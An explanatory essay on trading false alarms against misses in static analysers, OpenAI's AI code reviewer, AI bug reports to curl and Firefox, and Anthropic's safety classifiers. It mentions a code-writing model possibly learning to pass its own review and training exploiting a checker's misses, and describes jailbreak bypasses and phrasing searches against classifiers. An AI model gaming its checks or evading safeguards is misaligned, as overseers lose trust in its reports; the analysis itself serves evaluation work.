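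This work made sense for Airbus because a missed error could be catastrophic and errors were already rare. Mauborgne notes in *ASTRÉE* that critical software has very few bugs, if any, so a tool that only searches for bugs should be useless to Airbus. Such a tool would usually find no bugs, which would be little proof that there were none.

### Bug finders that accept misses

Most software, unlike flight control software, has many bugs and changes every day, and nobody will spend years adapting an analyser to it. Coverity, a company that grew out of university research, sold a static analyser for such code. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) explain that they deliberately made the analyser unsound. When a construct caused too many false alarms or was too hard to analyse, the tool could skip it, along with the whole function or file if necessary. At the time,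 about 700 customers were using it on more than a billion lines of code.

False alarms mattered more to these customers than misses. Bessey and colleagues wrote that a false positive rate above 30% easily causes problems, and they aimed for less than 20%. For bug finders, this rate usually means the share of reports that are false, so a rate of 20% is a precision of 80%. The rate isn't comparable with the 10% to 20% of operations that general-purpose sound analysers flag wrongly.

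If the first three or so reports are false, people may give up on the tool. Once they expect false reports, they dismiss true ones that they don't understand, which makes the tool look even worse. One programmer insisted that the language allows writing one place beyond the end of an array, which it does not. A false positive rate based on users' labels therefore includes the users' own errors. Bessey and colleagues had hoped to eliminate false positives with better technology, but gave up that hope because users label even true reports as false.

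This led them to remove some checks that worked. For many years Coverity didn't report errors in the timing of parallel operations, because they were harder to explain to users than to find. They still welcomed more sophisticated analysis for suppressing false alarms, since users didn't have to follow the reasoning behind a report they never saw.

Some customers also ignored reports they accepted as true. Developers dismissed a crash because it would only lead to a phone call, or because the author of the code had left years ago. Improvements to the tool could also be unwelcome. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about 1,200 of them. Version 3.6 then found 3,600, and the manager was furious that the graph of errors had gone up and that the old version had missed so many. After such experiences, Coverity tried to keep changes in reported bugs below 5%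 per release.

Customers rarely noticed missed bugs unless they looked for them. Some planted bugs before a trial, and others checked whether the tool found a bug that had recently hurt them. Bessey and colleagues add that even a tool that is much better overall rarely finds everything that another finds. An owner who can tolerate the extra false alarms may therefore gain from using two.

Facebook ran into the problem of ignored reports with its own analyser, Infer. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the Infer team first ran it every night on the whole Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to developers. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, but the developers fixed almost none of them. The team then used the same analysis to post comments on each code change during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the reported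 issues.

The developers gave two reasons. During a review they are already thinking about the code, whereas a report from the nightly run interrupts other work. And a comment on a new change nearly always reaches the person who wrote it. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the first group of issues was small and came from existing code, while the reviews covered mainly new issues. But I think the jump from almost zero to 70% is too large for these differences alone to explain.

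A fix rate can differ from precision because a developer may change harmless code to get rid of a comment, or leave a real bug because the fix is too much work. Facebook used fix rates because nobody had time to judge every report in code that changed thousands of times a day. It counted a miss when a crash, an outside researcher or a security review revealed a bug that the analyser should have caught. For Zoncolan, its analyser for security flaws, Facebook counted about 11 misses over more than two years, which is a minimum because other misses may not have been discovered.

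Zoncolan routes each kind of alarm according to how reliable it is. The most reliable kinds go straight to the developer as comments, less certain ones go to the security engineer on duty, and the rest go on a list that security experts search when they review a project. Developers therefore see few false alarms, and security staff can still check the doubtful cases. Over six months, this process stopped 211 severe flaws in new changes and found another 122 in existing code.

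An analysis that accepts some misses can still be deep. One bug that Infer found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, involved a chain of 61 steps through several functions. Infer handles such chains by summarising what each function can return and using the summary wherever the function is called. For some kinds of bug, more than half of the fixes at Facebook involved chains across functions, which an analyser that looked at each function in isolation would have missed.

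### Proving that a bug is real

Sound analysers already had a theory that guarantees no misses. *Incorrectness Logic* (O'Hearn, 2020) gives bug finders a theory that guarantees no false alarms, developed as a mirror image of Hoare logic, the classical method for proving programs correct.

Let post(*c*, *p*) be the set of all states in which a program *c* can end if it starts in one of the states *p*. The two logics make opposite claims about a set *q* of end states:

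Hoare logic: post(*c*, *p*) ⊆ *q*

Incorrectness logic: *q* ⊆ post(*c*, *p*)

The first claim means that the program can end only in states from *q*, and the second means that it can reach every state in *q*. Suppose a program squares a whole number between −5 and 5. In Hoare logic, "the result is between −25 and 25" is true but loose. In incorrectness logic it is false, because no input gives 7. "The result is 9 or 16" is true in incorrectness logic, since 3 and 4 give those results, but false in Hoare logic.

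A true claim in Hoare logic stays true if we enlarge *q*, the set of end states it describes, so a sound analyser may use ranges that are too wide. In incorrectness logic, a true claim stays true if we shrink *q*, and if *q* contains a crash, the program can crash. A bug finder can therefore save time by ignoring some paths through a program and still report only real bugs. A test that finds a bug is the simplest proof of this kind, but incorrectness logic can cover many inputs at once.

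In *Incorrectness Separation Logic*, Raad, Berdine and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to programs that work with computer memory and derived an analysis that has no false positives by construction. In *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) turned this work into an analyser, Pulse-X, which found 15 new bugs.

These guarantees also rest on assumptions. Infer's detector for data races, a kind of timing error in parallel programs, comes with a theorem that it reports only real races. According to *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, the theorem assumes that functions never call themselves and that every yes-or-no condition can go either way. If a program contains a condition that is never true, the detector may still report a race in code that would run only if the condition were true. A crash that is possible in one function may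 also never happen in practice if no other part of the program calls the function with the input that triggers it.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a program has no run-time errors does not show that it does what its users want. If flight control software turned the aircraft left whenever the pilot steered right, Astrée could still pass it. To rule that out, someone has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and the specification can be wrong or incomplete. Verimag's *Industrial Case-Studies* warns that verification "becomes irrelevant if properties and/or assumptions are wrong". For AI systems, it is much harder to write a specification at all.

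The assumptions concern everything outside the code. For the analysis of the Airbus program, the engineers entered the possible range of every sensor input by hand. They rewrote some low-level functions in C and removed others, so the program that Astrée analysed differed slightly from the one used in flight. They also entered an upper limit of 3.6 million clock ticks, which is ten hours if a tick lasts 10 milliseconds. The proof does not cover a computer that stays on for longer. Each of these entries removes false alarms but can also hide real errors if it is wrong.

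False assumptions are often about arithmetic. In ordinary mathematics, √(*x* × *x*) is defined for every *x*. But if a computer stores *x* as a 32-bit whole number, 50,000 × 50,000 is too large for the format and typically comes out as −1,794,967,296, so the square root fails. Blanchet and colleagues mention a program prover, ESC, that was unsound for this kind of arithmetic. Rounding in calculations with fractions causes similar trouble. The École Normale Supérieure gives a short program that adds 1 to a large number, subtracts 1 from the same number, and then subtracts the second result from the first. The answer should be 2, but the computer prints 134,217,728. Astrée takes such rounding into account.

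A compiler must also translate the source code into machine instructions, and compilers have bugs too. Bessey and colleagues found that a very popular C++ compiler was reading memory it had already released. It worked by luck in normal use and crashed only when they ran it inside a debugger.

The analyser is a program and can contain errors. A fault in Coverity's early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Nobody noticed, because the only symptom was a lack of alarms. Coverity later used detailed unit tests, which run each part of the tool on small examples with known answers, to catch blatant faults. Subtle faults remained hard to find, because they may show up only in customers' code, which Coverity was rarely allowed to see. Facebook's race detector is known to have missed only three races in the year to March 2018, all because of errors in the detector.

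## AI code review: fewer false alarms at the price of missed bugs

Coverity let its bug finder miss some bugs so that programmers would trust its reports. OpenAI made a similar choice for an AI model that reviews code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the reviewer as part of Codex, the company's line of programming models. It comments on problems it finds in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company.

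OpenAI had already built an AI code critic, CriticGPT, a model from June 2024. Human judges preferred its critiques to those written by humans when the code contained bugs that people had inserted. But OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues judged it unsuitable for everyday use.

### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to save more than it costs. They give its expected value as

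P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

C(saved) is the harm the bug would have done, and C(checking) is the time a programmer spends finding out whether the comment is right. C(false alarm) is the further damage from a wrong comment, such as a needless change or lost trust. A comment is worth making if the total is above zero, which means that

P(correct) > (C(checking) + C(false alarm)) / (C(saved) + C(false alarm))

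This is the general cost rule for thresholds, with the time spent checking as a separate term. In an invented example, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a wrong comment wastes another 20.

| Suspected problem | Minutes saved if the comment is right | Value if 5% likely to be right | Value if 50% likely | Worth a comment above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in a note to other programmers | 5 | −29 | −18 | never |
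| Ordinary bug | 120 | −23 | +40 | 21% |
| Bug that takes a service down | 3,000 | +121 | +1,480 | 1% |

Pointing out the typo wastes five minutes even if the reviewer is certain to be right.

The case for precision depends on how programmers react to false alarms, because the formula alone doesn't favour it. With these numbers, the reviewer should mention a possible outage even at a 1% chance, and nearly all comments that close to the threshold would be wrong. But suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer catches 90 of 100 bugs and also raises 210 false alarms, so programmers tire of it, read only a third of its comments and fix 30 bugs. A second reviewer catches only 60 bugs but raises 20 false alarms, so programmers read 90% of its comments and fix 54. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass noisy systems, and they accepted "modestly reduced recall" to avoid this.

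Users can move the threshold with written instructions, which can tell the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz explains that GPT-5 has high recall and low precision when told to report everything, and the reverse when told to report only serious bugs. A project can store such instructions with its code, so a payment system can have a lower threshold than a research notebook.

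### How access to the whole codebase reduced both errors

Earlier AI reviewers mostly saw only the diff, the lines that a pull request adds and removes, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. For example, a change might make a function return an empty value when a file is missing, where it used to stop with an error. Whether this is a bug depends on the code that calls the function, which may be in another file. A reviewer that sees only the diff has to guess whether to comment, and may raise a false alarm or miss a crash. A reviewer with access to the repository, which holds all of the project's code, can look up every caller. If one of them seems to mishandle the empty value, the reviewer can run the code to check.

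Given only the diff, GPT-5 made many useful comments on popular open-source projects, but also many false ones. When Trębacz and colleagues gave it access to the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. The reviewer still has to guess sometimes, because it can't look up what the programmer intended and often can't reproduce the environment where the program will run.

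OpenAI also uses automated checkers while it trains models to write code, and it tunes them to catch as many mistakes as possible. No programmer reads their verdicts, so checking takes up almost no one's time and false alarms annoy nobody. If we assume that checking takes no time and count each false alarm as two minutes lost, the threshold for the ordinary bug in the table falls from 21% to under 2%. These checkers can also use extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer has to infer what the programmer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate training tasks. False alarms can still do harm in training, since a model trained to satisfy an oversensitive checker may write overcautious code.

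### What OpenAI's figures measure

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

OpenAI measured these results itself, on a product it offers to customers. Like Facebook's fix rates, the share of comments that lead to a code change is only a rough guide to precision. Authors often had Codex make the change for them, so accepting a harmless suggestion may have been easier than disputing it. The lower rate for AI-written code could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms there, or that people care less about code they didn't write.

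Trębacz says that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge review comments found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. She had trouble with her own code too, and once needed an hour to discover that a comment she had thought wrong was right. Quick judgements may therefore count some correct alarms as false.

None of these figures measures missed bugs. To study recall, Trębacz and colleagues took human-verified comments that an earlier reviewer had made on OpenAI's own code and counted how many of those problems the newer reviewer found. As they acknowledge, this test covers only known issues, so it leaves out every bug the earlier reviewer missed. Suppose there were 100 bugs, of which the earlier reviewer found 40. A newer reviewer that finds 36 of those and 10 of the other 60 scores 90% on the known bugs but has a true recall of 46%.

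The newer reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex. This gap matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes. Trębacz and colleagues also consider that the model could learn to write code that gets past its own review. They say there is no clean way to measure this, but they take the similar response rates on human and AI code as a sign that the review still works. That is weak evidence, because mistakes the model overlooks both when writing and when reviewing would not change those rates. They also report that fewer merged changes now need a bug fix later, which is closer to a count of missed bugs, but they give no figure or comparison group.

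### AI vulnerability reports and the people who check them

OpenAI's formula works when the people who benefit from correct alarms also have to deal with the false ones. Someone who sends a security report to another project's maintainers loses almost nothing if it is wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that anyone can cheaply prompt an AI model to find a "problem" in code, but answering the report is slow and expensive.

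The maintainers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, have documented the burden of false reports. Curl used to pay a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities, meaning bugs that an attacker could exploit. This made even a very unlikely claim worth sending in for a reporter with an AI model. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, counted nine reports in one week, of which the team confirmed one. Some of the others took a lot of time to disprove, and one report was 736 lines long.

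According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people also failed because they could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

The reports soon improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before the flood of AI reports. More of the remaining reports described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. But by May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). At that volume, the same precision means four to five times as many reports that don't lead to a confirmed vulnerability.

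Correct reports also take work, so an AI reviewer that raised no false alarms could still produce more reports than maintainers can handle. For each correct report, the team has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the bug first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg (2026) says curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July to recover. In October, with 22 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, they were still overloaded. Stenberg then announced that curl would handle reports of low or medium severity in public so that more people could help. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit those flaws before users have the fix.

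The confirmation rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. The report from a May scan of curl's code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that the security team spent hours on them and accepted one, rated low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs not presented as vulnerabilities, with barely any false alarms among them. A security engineer's week-long review in June, apparently with OpenAI's models, produced 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, writes that the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. So these tools were fairly precise at finding bugs but much less precise at finding vulnerabilities.

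### What a reproducible crash settles

The Mythos scan of curl "confirmed" its findings by rereading the source code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tried AI models that only read code, such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms to use widely. Its newer system has the model build and run a test case for each suspected bug. If Firefox crashes or misuses memory as the model predicted, the bug is real, and if the model can't reproduce the problem, the system drops it.

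This method found most of the 271 security bugs that Mozilla attributed to Mythos and fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In an earlier round, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox files and submitted 112 reports. SC Media quotes Mozilla as saying that the small test cases in those reports let its team quickly verify and reproduce each issue.

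A crash proves that a bug exists, but not that it endangers anyone. Some of the test cases in Anthropic's reports were irrelevant to security. Stenberg complains of reports in which an AI model combines options in a sequence that no real application would use. The sequence triggers something unexpected, but fixing it protects no users. The test must also respect the limits on a real attacker. When Mozilla's system looks for ways out of the browser's sandbox, which confines the code that displays web pages, the model is allowed to change only the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox. Without that restriction, it could report a false escape after removing the sandbox itself.

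Mozilla doesn't require proof that an attacker could exploit a bug. It rates memory errors with certain predictable symptoms as high severity and assumes that someone could exploit them with enough effort. This helps it miss fewer dangerous bugs and saves the time needed to build an attack. Mozilla still demands strong evidence that a bug exists, because a false alarm would waste its engineers' time.

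A good test case helped curl most when the flaw was serious. On 15 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The report included a packaged environment for reproducing the problem, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg now asks every reporter for a test case, because otherwise the maintainers have to write one.

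Requiring a test case can cause misses, though. Some real bugs depend on rare timing or unusual hardware, and a system that discards any report it can't reproduce will discard some of those bugs.

### Letting AI sort the alarms of other tools

AI models can also filter the alarms of a static analyser, but they may discard real bugs along with the false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests a filter called EVIDENT on 200 alarms, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false. An AI model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the suspicious code for a static analyser called Eva to examine. A badly built harness could make Eva miss a real bug.

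EVIDENT discarded none of the 40 real bugs with any of the four AI models tested. It also removed 102 of the 160 false alarms with GPT-5.5, and 78 with the weakest model. With GPT-5.5, an engineer would have to examine 98 alarms instead of 200, and the share of real bugs among them would rise from 20% to 41%. But 40 bugs are a small sample, so at 95% confidence the filter could still be discarding up to 7% of real bugs.

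Researchers tested AI filters at the Chinese technology company Tencent on 433 alarms, 328 of them false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that filters combining static analysis with an AI model removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping recall high. Inspecting an alarm by hand takes 10 to 20 minutes, so removing 94% of the false ones saves roughly 50 to 100 hours. If recall were 95%, for example, the filter would also discard about five of the 105 real bugs, and it would save time overall only if each discarded bug led to less than 10 to 20 hours of extra work on average.

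### Reading a review that found nothing

Trębacz says that people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to deploy. She doesn't think this is a big problem yet, but a reviewer tuned for precision is a poor basis for such trust. As an invented example, suppose that 100 changes each contain a serious bug, that a human reviewer working alone catches 50 of them, that the AI reviewer catches 40, and that the two reviewers' misses are independent.

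| Who reviews the changes | Bugs missed |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 50 |
| AI, then a human who is as careful as before | 30 |
| AI, then a human who skims whatever the AI passed and catches 10% of the remaining bugs | 54 |

In the last row, adding the AI reviewer makes the result slightly worse, even though the AI catches 40 bugs and raises no false alarms. If the AI and the human tend to miss the same bugs, the result in the second row gets worse too.

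The Mythos report on curl shows how a clean result can be wrong. It stated that the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, and it listed HTTP/2, a common web protocol, among the areas covered. But curl's *CVE-2026-18924* describes a use-after-free (the use of memory a program has already released) in the HTTP/2 code of every version from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0. The scan took place between the releases of 8.20.0 and 8.21.0, so the scanned code contained the flaw. The miss was minor, because the flaw is of low severity and affects only applications that use a rare feature. curl (2026) lists two more use-after-free flaws in version 8.20.0, although the maintainers may have fixed them before the scan.

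Scans by other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in the 8 to 10 months before Mythos scanned it, yet Mythos still found about twenty more bugs. A clean result from any one of these tools would have been weak evidence that the next would find nothing.

How much a clean AI review means depends largely on the reviewer's instructions. If it was told to report only serious problems with high confidence, it may have left out suspected bugs. For code where a missed bug would do serious damage, the owner can run a second review that reports every suspicion, with access to the whole repository and permission to run tests. This will produce more false alarms, but if the second review also finds no bugs, the owner has better grounds for confidence. The owner still needs the reviewer's miss rate on similar code to know how much better.

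## Filtering dangerous requests and answers in AI products

A safety classifier is a smaller AI model that checks what users ask a larger model and what the larger model answers. It looks for content that would help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. If it misses such content, the user gets a harmful answer. If it raises a false alarm, someone with a legitimate question gets a refusal. The classifier's decision takes effect before anyone has checked it, whereas programmers can ignore a mistaken comment from an AI code reviewer.

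### How the classifiers work

Anthropic trains what it calls constitutional classifiers. Its researchers write a constitution, a list of rules for what content to allow and block, and use an AI model to generate many examples of both. The classifiers learn from those examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that filter requests and answers on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased compute use by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for a successor that uses much less compute.

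The cheaper design has two stages, and Anthropic uses the same structure to guard Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a probe first screens all traffic using the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, and blocking depends on both results. The first stage has to be the sensitive one, as in the WHO's sequence of HIV tests.

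OpenAI built a similar cascade for biology. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology, followed by a reasoning model that examines those that are.

### When the same request can be harmless or harmful

Many dangerous requests are dual-use, meaning that the answers are equally useful to honest and malicious people. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. If a security engineer and a thief type the same request, a classifier that processes only the text gives both the same score, however well it is trained. The product must then either refuse the engineer or help the thief.

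Anthropic therefore sorts requests about cybersecurity by how much they favour attackers over defenders:

| Kind of request | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing an organisation's publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
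| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow |

Under this scheme, blocking an honest security tester counts as a correct alarm, although the tester would surely call it a false one. Anthropic's statements about false positives cover only content that its rules allow, so they leave out many legitimate users whom the classifiers block.

### The safety margin at launch

Anthropic deliberately sets a low threshold for its classifiers, so they block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable 5 as much larger than in any earlier launch. By the cost rule, if helping one attacker is 10,000 times as bad as refusing one honest user, the classifier should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful.

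Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. This filter was close to the trivial checker that flags everything, but it was useful as a stopgap because people could use the model for everything else while Anthropic worked on a better classifier. Anthropic estimates that waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

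At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is easy to misread in three ways:

- It is an average over all users, most of whom presumably rarely ask about biology or hacking. A biology teacher could have hit the classifier in nearly every session.
- It counts sessions, and a session can contain many checks. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would interrupt 4.9% of harmless sessions with 50 independent checks each.
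- It includes correct alarms, though probably few of them. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier flagged 4% of all sessions, at most one alarm in 400 would be correct.

Around the time of the launch, an anonymous tester measured false alarms more directly by giving the model 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that the classifiers blocked 43 of the questions, or 36%, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

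| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall 36% depends on the tester's mix of subjects. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but the gap between biology and mathematics is far too large for that. The classifier apparently reacted more to a question's topic than to any danger in it, as Anthropic's description would suggest. The result may also change, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, as The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out.

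### What changed between June and September

An update that changes the number of blocks may have moved the threshold, improved the classifier or changed the rules about what counts as harmful. Anthropic's three main updates to the Fable safeguards differ in which of these they did.

| Date in 2026 | Effect on false alarms | Evidence on misses | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June, cybersecurity | More, in routine coding | Over 99% of cases of one reported bypass blocked | Training on one known miss, and in effect a lower threshold |
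| 7 August, biology | Fallbacks down about 85% | No miss rate published | A higher threshold and a better classifier, in unknown proportions |
| 1 September, cybersecurity (Fable 5.1) | Fewer than Fable 5 at launch | Nearly all harmful test examples flagged | Looser rules for source code, probably with a better classifier |

The June update followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers should have kept it from discussing. The American government learned of the report and imposed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

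The 99% in Anthropic's announcement applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier misses other attacks. Anthropic also acknowledges that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't give a number, so we can't tell whether the new classifier has a better ROC curve than the old one.

The prevented harm may also have been small. According to Anthropic, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had only reached into the safety margin. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to those models could check it.

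For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says the classifier is now better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and the company's diagram also shows the boundary moving to let more requests through.

A drop of 85% in fallbacks, the cases in which a weaker model answers instead, is compatible with very different changes in the miss rate. Take the earlier example of two bell curves with means 2 apart, where a threshold that misses 0.1% of flawed items flags 86% of flawless ones. Since nearly all requests are harmless, cutting fallbacks by 85% means flagging about 13% of them:

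| How the owner gets from 86% to 13% false alarms | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the threshold on the same classifier | 0.1% | 19% |
| Also improves the classifier, so that the means are 4 apart | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Users would notice the same improvement in both cases. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. That is evidence against the first row, but "generally" could mean a miss rate of 0.2% or 5%.

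Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept Fable 5's biology safeguards but changed the rules for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model may now search source code for vulnerabilities but still may not search compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. An alarm that was correct under the old rules can be false under the new ones, so part of the change in false alarms comes from the new rules rather than the classifier's skill.

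The classifier probably improved too. It blocked much less purely defensive coding than Fable 5's classifier did, though more than the classifier for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. It also flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests. But by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 300 such examples would be consistent with a miss rate of 1%, and the test examples didn't come from an attacker who was adapting to the classifier.

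### How often do the classifiers miss?

ExploitBench is a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, a miss rate of 0.7%. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 2%, and they weren't quite independent because they covered only 41 vulnerabilities. The safeguards took 27 turns on average to raise an alarm, so the test measured whether they eventually stopped the attack.

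Tests in which someone tries to defeat the safeguards are more informative:

- Anthropic built an AI attacker that had up to 400 turns per task and could try again after a block. It completed 5% of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under their normal safeguards.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete long ones.
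- In a public competition with prizes, participants made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one task, and no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful tasks.
- Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions to Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, it got useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. With 100 questions, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

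These results suggest that the cyber safeguards are hard to defeat, but that skilled people can partly defeat them within days. The competition is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because participants could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. All of these tests concern cybersecurity, so they don't show whether the August update lets dangerous biology content through more often.

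### When users search for the misses

A filter's average miss rate is misleading because attackers change their requests as they learn how the filter works, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance in response to how radiologists read mammograms.

A miss rate is an average over some collection of harmful requests. If a harmful request can be phrased in 1,000 ways, and the classifier always catches 999 of them and never catches the other, its average miss rate is 0.1%. An attacker who tries the phrasings one by one will need about 500 attempts on average to find the one that works. When he uses that phrasing from then on, the miss rate is 100%, and if he publishes it, the same rate applies to everyone else who uses it.

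If the misses were purely random, with a chance of 0.1% on every attempt, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for each harmful answer. A project that takes 20 answers would need 20,000 attempts. With the one phrasing that always works, it takes about 520. The two classifiers have the same average miss rate, but the second is much easier to abuse. (Training an AI model against a checker can also find its misses in this way, without anyone intending it.)

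The prize competition illustrates the same problem. Two of the 100,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.002%, but an attacker needs only one method that works.

Testers can better estimate the real risk by measuring how much time and skill it takes to find something the filter misses, and what the attacker gains from it. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that reveals only what a free scanner would find scores zero, and one at the most serious level requires a fast response.

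The attacker in the example also triggers about 500 alarms before the first success, and the developer can act on them together even though each one alone is weak evidence. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread across many requests. But a virologist doing ordinary work may trigger many alarms too, so a rule for suspending accounts needs its own threshold, which can also produce false positives and false negatives.

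Charging for blocked requests can also slow the search. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, customers using Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 pay for biology requests that the classifiers block before any answer appears. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, but it also makes every false alarm in biology slightly more expensive for honest customers. Anthropic justifies it by saying that biology is among the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

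### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

People couldn't review millions of conversations while users waited, so Anthropic refers flagged requests to a weaker model instead. At launch this model was Opus 4.8, and by August it was Opus 5 for biology requests. The user sees a notice and usually gets an answer, so a false alarm makes the answer somewhat worse instead of blocking it.

The threshold for flagging a request should be lower when false alarms do less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a miss does 100,000 units of harm, refusing a harmless request does 10, and answering it with the weaker model does 1 because the answer is worse. A classifier that refuses flagged requests should then flag those with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful, while one that sends them to the weaker model should flag those above 0.001%. A developer with a fallback can therefore use a wider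 safety margin and miss fewer attacks.

The fallback prevents only the additional harm that the stronger model could have done. An attacker whose request goes to Opus 4.8 may still get help from it, unless the model refuses or its safeguards block the request. In the formula, a miss therefore counts as the difference between the harm the two models could do. When both models can perform a task, this difference is small and there is little reason to switch.

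A false alarm still leaves the conversation on the weaker model until the user switches back, and if the flagged message is still there, the classifier may flag it again. The classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 also check files and search results that the model reads, so a document can trigger a switch even when the user's own message would not.

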